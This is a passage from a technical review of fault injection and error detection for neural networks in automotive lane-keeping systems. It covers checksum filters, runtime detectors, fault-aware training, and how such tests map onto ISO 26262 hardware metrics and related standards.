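A checksum can detect errors without a full copy. Suppose a layer has 64 filters. Engineers add the intact filters together, weight by weight, and store the result as a 65th filter. Because convolution consists of multiplications and additions, the output of this filter at any position must equal the sum of the other 64 outputs there. If a fault changes one of those 64 outputs from 5 to 9, their sum differs from the 65th output by 4. If the fault changes it from 5 to zero, the difference is 5. A checksum therefore catches plausible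 wrong values that a range check misses.

The extra filter adds 1/64, or 1.6%, to the layer's multiplications, and summing the outputs adds more work. The software must compare the sums before applying the activation function, because the function would destroy the equality. Floating-point rounding makes the sums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance and misses errors smaller than that. It also misses a corrupted input, because all 65 filters use it and the sums still agree.

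Schmedding and colleagues list two checksum methods that also correct errors, Structural Coding and RADAR. Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues adapted an algorithmic check for small networks on microcontrollers to reduce its running time.

### Runtime detection in two phases

In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) present a detector that combines a quick check with test images. They tested it by injecting 4,160 weight faults into ResNet-20, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

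In the first phase, the software adds up the activations after each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds the fault-free average by more than six standard deviations. In the second phase, it compares the scores of the two most likely labels. If the scores are close, a fault could easily have changed the answer, so the software runs a few stored test images and compares the results with the fault-free predictions. Turco and colleagues chose these images from the injection results, starting with the one that exposed the most faults.

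| Test images | Wrong predictions detected | Dangerous faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first phase only) | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.67% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

The two columns differ so much because a few faults cause most of the wrong predictions. A fault counted as dangerous if it caused at least one wrong prediction, and 645 did. The first phase found about 111 of them, mainly flips in the highest exponent bit, which ruin the result for almost every image. The other 534 rarely changed a prediction and had no visible effect on the sums. According to the abstract, such faults make up 1.4% of all critical faults, but the results show that the 1.4% refers to wrong predictions. Even with 21 test images, about 48 dangerous faults remained undetected.

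The second column may matter more for a car, because a weight fault that rarely changes the output may first change it when a pedestrian appears.

The evaluation used different images for tuning and testing, but the same 4,160 faults. The test images had already exposed these faults during tuning, so the 92.5% doesn't show how many new faults those images would find. The tester should also split the fault list, choose the thresholds and test images with one part, and report the coverage on the other. The first phase has only an upper limit, so a fault that sets activations to zero would lower the sum and go undetected in that phase.

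The second phase is expensive. Without any fault, 5.525% of the images triggered it. With 21 test images each time, the average extra work is

21 × 5.525% = 116%

which is more than running the whole network twice. Five test images would add 28%. At 50 milliseconds per image, a set of 21 takes about a second, and in the OpenPilot experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the flips that steered right caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average. Running one test image after every 20 camera frames would add only 5%, but the full set would take 21 seconds.

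### Training with injected faults

Engineers can also try to make the network itself more tolerant of faults. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) made three changes to ResNet44, an image classifier. They capped its activations at 6 from the start of training, injected faults during training, and moved the cap to before the normalization layers. The injected faults corrupted random blocks of a feature map, a pattern taken from beam tests and circuit simulations. Single bit flips had no noticeable effect on training.

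With all three changes, the share of faults that caused a wrong label on CIFAR-10 fell from more than 37.5% to 3.7%. Inference took no longer, but training took about 70 minutes instead of 50. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy without faults fell from 69.53% to 69.48%, a difference of five of the 10,000 test images.

The team then repeated the injection with NVBitFI, the instruction-level tool, so that the network was not tested only with the injector used in training. Injecting random values across a whole warp of 32 threads caused less than a tenth as many wrong labels as before on CIFAR-10 and about a third as many on CIFAR-100.

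Cavagnero and colleagues limited the network's activations, then injected faults during training, then reordered the layers. Adding the faults helped very little, and the large gain came after the reordering. They had no network with limited activations and reordered layers but without fault training, so the study doesn't show that the injected faults caused the improvement. The reordering alone might explain it.

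About as many faults changed the output with protection as without it, but the top label stayed correct more often. The gain may therefore not carry over to a network that computes a lane position or steering angle instead of a label.

### Evidence from automotive networks

The results for HarDNN, Aspis, the Turin detector and fault-aware training all come from image classifiers. The two steering networks in *Ranger* are closer to driver assistance, but their results measure wrong outputs, not how a car would move.

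Geissler and colleagues also tested a vehicle classifier on images from traffic cameras. They counted an error as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example if a pedestrian was classified as a car or as background. For the most frequent types of critical error, Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of the cases caused by weight faults and more than 91% of those caused by activation faults. However, the network only had to classify objects, not find them in a scene.

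*Evaluating single event upsets in deep neural networks for semantic segmentation* measures sensitivity layer by layer and bit by bit in networks that label every pixel, which are used in autonomous driving among other applications. Such measurements help engineers choose what to protect in a lane detector. The second phase of the Turin detector would need a different trigger in a lane detector, because a lane centre has no second most likely label.

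In the closed-loop experiments described earlier, Hegde and colleagues found 14 drives in which a fault in YOLOP made the car leave its lane. These drives are suitable for testing range limits or checksums, and repeating them with such protection would take about three minutes of computing time. Repeating all 9,000 drives would take about 33 core-hours and would also show whether the protection creates new hazards.

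### Alarms without faults and faults in the protection

A car that processes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so even rare false alarms add up. Geissler and colleagues saw no out-of-range activations in their fault-free tests, which included 1,000 photographs for three of the networks. At 95% confidence, 1,000 photographs without a false alarm are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or one false alarm every 17 seconds. To show that the rate is below one in ten hours, a tester needs about 30 hours of varied driving without a false alarm. Low sun or a wet road may produce activations that never occurred in training. If the software limits these activations without raising an alarm, it changes the output of a fault-free network.

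A small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of the protection. In the earlier example, critical faults in YOLOP's weights occurred at a rate of 25 FIT, or once in 40 million hours, but a lower detection rate for pedestrians affects every car all the time. The tester should therefore compare the protected and unprotected networks on hard scenes, without injecting faults, before counting the prevented failures.

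The protection also adds fault sites. Suppose a range limit of 45 is stored in unprotected memory as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping its highest exponent bit changes it to about 10⁻³⁷, and the software then reduces every positive activation in that layer to almost zero. If the limit is exactly 1, the same flip makes it infinite and disables the check. The second campaign therefore has to inject faults into the stored limits, the extra copies, the checksum filters and the code that compares them, as well as the original weights.

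## Combining fault injection with ISO 26262 tests

ISO 26262 includes fault injection among its tests, so engineers can add neural network faults to tests that a carmaker already plans. However, the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, notes that the standard is neither an EU or UN regulation nor a condition for approving a vehicle.

### Fault injection at each test level

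Development under ISO 26262 follows a V-shaped model. On the left side, engineers refine a safety goal, such as preventing unintended lane departures, into requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. On the right side, they test the parts, then the assembled system and finally the vehicle. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues describe uses for fault injection on both sides. It can reveal cases that a specification omits, and during testing it activates safety mechanisms that stay idle in normal driving.

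For each ASIL, the standard marks a method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o), as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Developers can use a different method if they give a reason.

| Level | Part | Fault injection by ASIL | Object tested | Suitable network fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept simulation | 3 | No grade | Model of the function and the car | Wrong or missing lane centre at the controller's input | The car stays within its lane margin |
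| Hardware | 5 | A, B: +; C, D: ++ | Accelerator and memory | Stuck-at signals, bit flips in flip-flops | Coverage and failure rate meet the targets for the ASIL |
| Software unit | 6 | A to C: +; D: ++ | The network, or one function such as a range check | Changed weight, NaN or random activation | The unit returns a usable value or an error code |
| Software integration | 6 | A, B: +; C, D: ++ | Network, image processing and monitoring together | Corrupted feature map, late or missing output | The monitoring software reports the fault in time |
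| Hardware-software integration | 4 | A: +; B: + or ++, depending on the purpose; C, D: ++ | Software on the car's own computer | Two flipped bits in one code word of error-correcting memory | The error report reaches the software, which stops using the weights |
| System | 4 | A, B: +; C, D: ++ | Camera, computer and steering | Frozen image, shifted lane centre | The system warns the driver and limits the steering in time |
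| Vehicle | 4 | A, B: depending on the purpose; C, D: ++ | Complete car on a test track | Replay of an error found at a lower level | The car stays in its lane and a driver can take over |

Hitex's *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018) gives the grades for software units, and *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* gives the ++ for ASIL C and D at system level. Both describe the standard's first edition, so an engineer should check every grade in the table against the 2018 edition before putting it in a safety plan. This is especially important for Part 4, which grades the same test separately for several purposes.

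Embitel's *Fault injection testing of safety critical automotive software* quotes ISO 26262's examples of fault injection for software units, which are corrupting variables, changing code and corrupting processor registers. A neural network's weights are also stored values, so changing them fits this description. Salay and colleagues count fault injection among the techniques that apply directly to neural networks.

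Integration tests also need to show that a fault in the neural network doesn't spread to other parts of the system. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) points out that cars can combine perception software developed to ASIL B with steering software developed to ASIL D on the same hardware. A tester can make the network hang or overload the shared memory, then check that the steering software still gets its computing time and limits the steering angle.

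### Finding the time limit in a concept simulation

In the concept phase, the network may not exist yet, so testers inject the errors it might produce. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues did this for the steering control of a small urban vehicle. The vehicle got its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors instead of a camera, but its controller also corrected a sideways offset. Extra blocks in the simulation, called saboteurs, replaced the position signal or the steering command while the vehicle took a bend at a city junction at up to 45 km/h.

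The vehicle was 1.19 metres wide and the lane 2.5 metres, so the largest permitted offset was

(2.5 − 1.19) / 2 = 0.655 metres

The steering also had to stay below its mechanical limit. The team varied the duration of each fault to find how long the vehicle could tolerate it. This gives the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes.

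The paper reports 645 milliseconds for steering faults and 625 for faults in the position signal, but concludes that the vehicle can tolerate a permanent failure of the position signal for only 177 milliseconds. It does not explain why these figures differ. At 20 frames a second, a camera system captures three full frames in 177 milliseconds and twelve in 625, so a check that waits for five bad frames before it reacts would be too slow under the shorter limit. The design should use the shorter limit until someone explains the difference.

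Detection, the software's decision and the steering response must all fit within this interval. The two-phase detector described earlier needs about a second for its full set of 21 test images, so it would be too slow for either limit.

The same simulations can support the ASIL rating, which depends partly on whether a driver could prevent the harm. Without a model of the driver, however, they show only how much time a driver would have.

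### Coverage and failure-rate targets

Part 5 of the standard sets numerical targets for hardware. They depend on how each fault could violate a safety goal:

- A **single-point fault** can do so directly, in a part without any safety mechanism.
- A **residual fault** can do so in a part that has a safety mechanism, because the mechanism misses it.
- A **latent fault** does no harm by itself, but neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it, and it becomes dangerous together with another fault. One example is a broken error-correction circuit.
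- A **safe fault** does not significantly increase the probability of a violation.

Diagnostic coverage describes the safety mechanisms of one part:

diagnostic coverage = failure rate that the mechanisms detect or control / failure rate they are meant to cover

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) and the latent fault metric (LFM) describe all the hardware involved in a safety goal. If *T* is its total failure rate, and *S*, *R* and *L* are the rates of single-point, residual and latent faults, then

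SPFM = 1 − (*S* + *R*) / *T*

LFM = 1 − *L* / (*T* − *S* − *R*)

Both metrics are ratios, so a chip with a high failure rate could meet their targets and still fail often. Part 5 therefore also limits the average rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal. This rate includes *S* and *R*, plus a usually small contribution from combinations of faults.

| Target | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
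|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | none | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | none | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Failure rate | none | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

For ASIL B, the standard recommends these values but does not require them. The failure-rate target covers all components whose failure could violate the safety goal, from the camera to the steering motor, so the chip that runs the network can account for only part of the allowed rate.

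### From injected faults to a failure rate

Likhopoy, Park and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, report a fault injection campaign by Samsung and Siemens on an automotive neural processor for camera images. The goal was 90% coverage, for ASIL B. The main safety mechanism was a software self-test that ran known calculations on the processor and compared a checksum of the results with a stored value. A timer raised an alarm if the processor hung.

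The team ran the chip design on an emulator, a machine that reproduces a chip's circuits in configurable hardware. They recorded a golden run, fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1, repeated the test, and noted whether an alarm appeared and whether any observed signal changed. One of the processing units, PU0, gave these results:

| Outcome | Faults |
|---|---|
| Alarm, and an observed signal changed | 3,827 |
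| No alarm, but an observed signal changed | 132 |
| No alarm and no visible change | 281 |
| Not injected, because nothing reads the affected logic or memory | 454 |
| **Total** | **4,694** |

Of the 281 faults without a visible effect, formal analysis showed that 19 could not reach the relevant signals, and experts judged another 227 to be safe. Likhopoy and colleagues count all of these as covered, along with the 454 that they did not inject:

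(3,827 + 454 + 19 + 227) / 4,694 = 96.4%

They calculated the same figure for the other blocks and weighted each block by its share of the failure rate. The weighted average was 91.49%, just above their target of 91.21%, which is the required 90% plus a sampling margin of 1.21%.

The paper gives only relative failure rates, so a residual rate requires an assumption. If permanent faults in these blocks occur at 200 FIT, the uncovered rate is

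200 × (1 − 0.9149) = 17 FIT

This is below the 100 FIT allowed for ASIL B but above the 10 FIT for ASIL D. If another 30 FIT were latent, the LFM would be 1 − 30/183, or 84%, which is enough for ASIL C but not for D.

#### What the 91.49% includes

The result depends heavily on expert judgement. If the faults that only experts judged safe were counted as uncovered, the average would fall to 87.1%, below the ASIL B target, and the residual rate would rise to 26 FIT. If every fault without a visible effect were harmless, the residual rate would be only about 4 FIT.

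Some of the experts' reasons apply only to the current software. For example, they called a fault safe if it affected a feature that the software doesn't use, but an update or a new network might use that feature. They also called a fault safe if it only slowed the processor down. For a network that has to process 20 frames a second, a late result can be as harmful as a wrong one. Likhopoy and colleagues leave such delays to system-level tests, so those tests must cover them.

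The paper calls the 91.49% diagnostic coverage, but because it counts safe faults as covered, it is closer to the SPFM. For the block that controls the processor, the choice of faults to count changes the result enormously:

| Faults included in the calculation | PU0 | PU2 | Control block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed faults, with safe ones counted as covered | 96.4% | 86.4% | 63.4% |
| Injected faults that nobody had classified as safe | 95.8% | 84.1% | 12.6% |
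| Injected faults that changed an observed signal | 96.7% | 99.3% | 71.6% |

The last row resembles the approach in *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020), which injects only faults that would make the system fail if it had no safety mechanism. This measures the mechanism clearly but leaves out faults whose effects the chosen test never triggers.

In the control block, the self-test raised an alarm for only 241 of 4,582 faults. Most of the 63.4% comes from 2,532 faults in logic and memory that nothing reads. The block accounts for 2% of the failure rate, so it hardly affects the average. But the gate-level and training studies described earlier found that control faults can be unusually harmful, so an engineer should look at this block separately.

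#### Tests that expose faults

The first tests detected 37% of the injected faults in PU0 and 38% in PU2. The first test for PU2 came from the real software and left many registers and control circuits unused. The tests detected 90% of the faults in PU0 after five rounds of improvement and 82% in PU2 after eight.

Very large or very small input values often push a result to the limit of its number range, where the chip cuts it off, so one flipped bit may not change the output. The team therefore used values near the middle of the range and balanced positive and negative products so that their sum stayed close to zero. They also bypassed circuits that could hide an error from the next stage.

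An advantage of a separate self-test is that these patterns probably expose more faults than ordinary road images would. But a self-test detects a permanent fault only when it runs, and it cannot detect a particle strike that corrupts one camera frame between two tests. Efody notes in *Whose fault is it?* that ISO 26262 also requires engineers to analyse transient faults. The campaign injected only permanent faults, so the 91.49% covers only part of the hardware assessment.

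#### Metrics for a network without protection

Masking by the network can produce a good SPFM without any safety mechanism. In the earlier YOLOP calculation, bit flips in unprotected weights occurred at 4,970 FIT, and 0.5% of them were assumed to be critical, which gave about 25 FIT. If all the other flips count as safe, the SPFM is 99.5%, which is enough for ASIL D even though the diagnostic coverage is zero. However, the failure rate of about 25 FIT still exceeds the ASIL D limit.

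Counting those flips as safe also requires a campaign on varied road scenes, repeated whenever the network is retrained.

### Testing software checks before the chip exists

A self-test needs a processor to run its software, but the complete chip may not be ready until late in development. Nabil, Saied and colleagues solve this in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* with a hybrid setup. The emulator runs only the circuit under test, while an ordinary computer simulates the main processor and runs Linux, the driver software and the checks. The two exchange complete read and write operations.

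The Siemens team tested NVIDIA's NVDLA accelerator while it ran the classifier ResNet18 on small photographs in ten classes. They injected faults into signals used for convolution, pooling and activation functions, and compared the results with a fault-free "golden" run. The hybrid setup was ten times as fast as emulating the entire chip and 1,000 times as fast as simulating it. NVDLA took up 0.12% of the emulator's capacity, or 0.68% with the fault-injection circuitry, whereas a small version of it filled 35% of an FPGA.

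The paper reports an accuracy loss of about 10% for single faults and 95% for 32 simultaneous faults, but it also calls the 10% a "detection rate", so it is unclear what the numbers measure. A network that lost 95% of its accuracy would be right at most 5% of the time, while guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. This can happen if the faulty network keeps giving the same kind of wrong answer, or the 95% might be the share of runs in which the check detected a difference.

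Nabil and colleagues describe multiple faults as more realistic than single ones. One physical defect can corrupt many signals, but 32 independent faults at once are extremely unlikely. They also injected faults into signals chosen for their importance. The study demonstrates a fast way to test software checks, but it doesn't provide a coverage figure for NVDLA that an engineer could compare with an ASIL target.

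Their other test, on a simple communication controller, shows more clearly how checks can complement one another. They fixed 41 signals at 0 and at 1, for a total of 82 faults:

| Check | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Time limit | 44.0% |
| Checksum | 48.7% |
| Reading back the data sent | 65.0% |
| Time limit and checksum | 91.4% |
| Time limit and reading back | 96.3% |

The time limit catches faults that block a transfer, and the other checks catch wrong data. The best combination of checks missed three faults. A lane detector also needs both kinds of check, because a frozen output can look plausible.

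### Why a learned function fits the standard poorly

The hardware metrics apply to a neural accelerator much as they do to any other chip. Part 6, on software, fits neural networks less well because it assumes that engineers specify what each component must do and then check the program against the specification. Nobody can write complete rules for recognizing a pedestrian, so developers train a network on examples. A training set cannot replace a specification because it covers only a finite number of situations and may leave out dangerous ones.

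Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that the first edition of Part 6 lists for software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a trained network. A rule against using the same variable name twice, for example, has no equivalent for a network's weights.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated how much of Part 6 remains usable, counting highly recommended methods twice as heavily as recommended ones. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain. The missing specification is therefore the main obstacle to testing, while the opaque weights are the main obstacle to inspecting the software.

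Fault injection partly makes up for the lack of a specification, because the golden run shows what the network would have done without the fault. But if the network misses a pedestrian both with and without the fault, the comparison does not reveal the error.

A partial specification can supply an independent criterion. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A similar rule for a lane detector could reject lanes of impossible width or a lane centre that jumps two metres between frames. Engineers can use these rules as checks in the car and as pass criteria in a fault injection campaign.

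Such rules require an intermediate result to check. Salay and colleagues advise against networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, because they have no separate components to test. Such networks also provide no lane centre in which a tester could inject or measure an error.

### Where training faults belong

Three other documents cover problems that ISO 26262 handles poorly or leaves out. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera system cannot cope with low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and adds guidance on training data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses artificial intelligence and functional safety across all industries.

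| Document | Type and year | Faults that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | International standard, second edition, 2018 | Hardware faults in the car; programming mistakes; faulty development tools |
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Weak performance that remains after training, whatever its cause |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Annotation faults and faults in the training run, as well as faults in the trained network |
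| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | General guidance without requirements |

ISO's catalogue lists Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) as "to be revised", a status dated 8 July 2024. The 2018 edition applies until ISO publishes a replacement. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, since ISO must convert or withdraw such specifications after six years at most. A project should record which edition of each document it follows and check for new ones.

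A fault in the training run is hard to classify as either a random hardware fault or a design fault. A defective processor in a data centre may corrupt the weights at random, but every car then receives the same wrong weights. For the cars, this is a systematic fault that exists from the first day, so a rate in FIT has no useful meaning. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, engineers consider whether a development tool could introduce an error and how likely they would be to notice it. They can treat the training program and its computers as such a tool and use the injection experiments on training runs to measure how often their checks detect a fault.

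Annotation faults can fall under more than one document. Suppose a project allows 2% of pedestrian annotations to be missing. If 10% are missing, the dataset violates this requirement, and the project has to find and correct the data fault under ISO/PAS 8800. If the dataset meets the limit but the network still misses too many distant pedestrians, the problem falls under ISO 21448. The campaigns that corrupt 10% or 30% of the annotations can help engineers choose the limit.

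### Extending existing tests or adding separate evidence

Extending the existing tests is practical because the hazards, harm limits and test vehicles already exist, and a steering controller has to cope with a wrong lane centre whether a bit flip or a bad annotation caused it. Andreasyan and colleagues list fault injection campaigns among the main costs of certification, which is a reason to avoid running two unrelated programmes, but their paper is an analysis without experiments and does not measure those costs.

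In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues argue that hardware reliability does not show how well a network finds pedestrians, so this needs separate evidence. Their proposed measure, functional reliability, combines recall, precision and how closely the predicted boxes fit the objects. They give recall the most weight because a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, while a false detection mainly causes unnecessary braking. They suggest separate scores for objects 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away, since the braking distances they cite are 10 metres at 30 km/h and 29 metres at 50 km/h. They do not specify the weights or the minimum score.

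One of their calculations shows why the two kinds of evidence have to meet somewhere. If a detector finds a pedestrian with a probability of 90.2% in each frame, and the software accepts detections that appear in at least two of three frames, the probability rises to

0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 = 97.3%

This holds only if mistakes in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a corrupted weight affects all three frames. The 90.2% is also an average precision from a benchmark, not the probability of finding a pedestrian.

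The data and the training need separate evidence, because hardware coverage does not measure the quality of the annotations. For faults in the car, extending the ISO 26262 tests is usually enough, provided the tests use the functional measures. For example, a tester could measure recall for pedestrians 10 to 20 metres away with and without injected faults, instead of counting changed outputs.

### Passing assumptions from one level to the next

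Each level of testing relies on assumptions that only another level can check. *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* proposes injecting faults into early models and using the results to choose where to inject faults in the finished implementation. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application* extends this idea to the whole development process, starting with the system requirements.

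For lane centering, the chain could look like this, with invented results except for the time limit from the concept simulation:

1. **Concept simulation.** The car stays in its lane if a wrong lane centre lasts no longer than 177 milliseconds. The engineers turn this into a requirement for the software and assume that the real steering responds as fast as the model.
2. **Injection into the trained network.** Range limits and a check on the lane width catch 95% of the bit flips that move the lane centre by more than 20 centimetres. This assumes that hardware faults look like single bit flips in weights.
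3. **Hardware campaign.** The chip also produces blocks of zeros, which the range limits miss. The 95% no longer applies, and the engineers repeat the previous step with the new error patterns.
4. **Hardware-software integration.** The computer takes 120 milliseconds to report a memory error, and the software takes another 100 to react. Each time looks acceptable alone, but together they exceed 177 milliseconds.
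5. **System and vehicle tests.** The real steering motor responds more slowly than the simulated one. The engineers correct the model and calculate a shorter time limit.

The fourth step shows why passing every test separately is not enough. TIARA's comparison of simulated drives with real electronics, described earlier, is a small test of this kind. *RESCUE* (2019) also treats fault injection late in development as a way to check earlier assumptions. It describes typical campaigns as running hundreds of thousands of gate-level simulations.

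If a measured value misses its target, the engineers have to reconsider both the design and the number. According to Verification Academy's *Formal Techniques for Optimizing ISO 26262 Fault Analysis*, missing a hardware metric's target leads to a new evaluation of the component's safety concept. In the example, the engineers might choose a faster check, reduce the permitted speed or add a steering limiter independent of the network.

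Software updates can invalidate earlier results too. A retrained network needs a new fault injection campaign on its weights, but the concept simulation may still apply if the controller and the car are unchanged. The hardware circuits also stay the same, but the new network may use an accelerator feature that experts had dismissed as unused, so the faults they called safe need another review. That review is practical only if the engineers recorded the software version and the reason for each decision.
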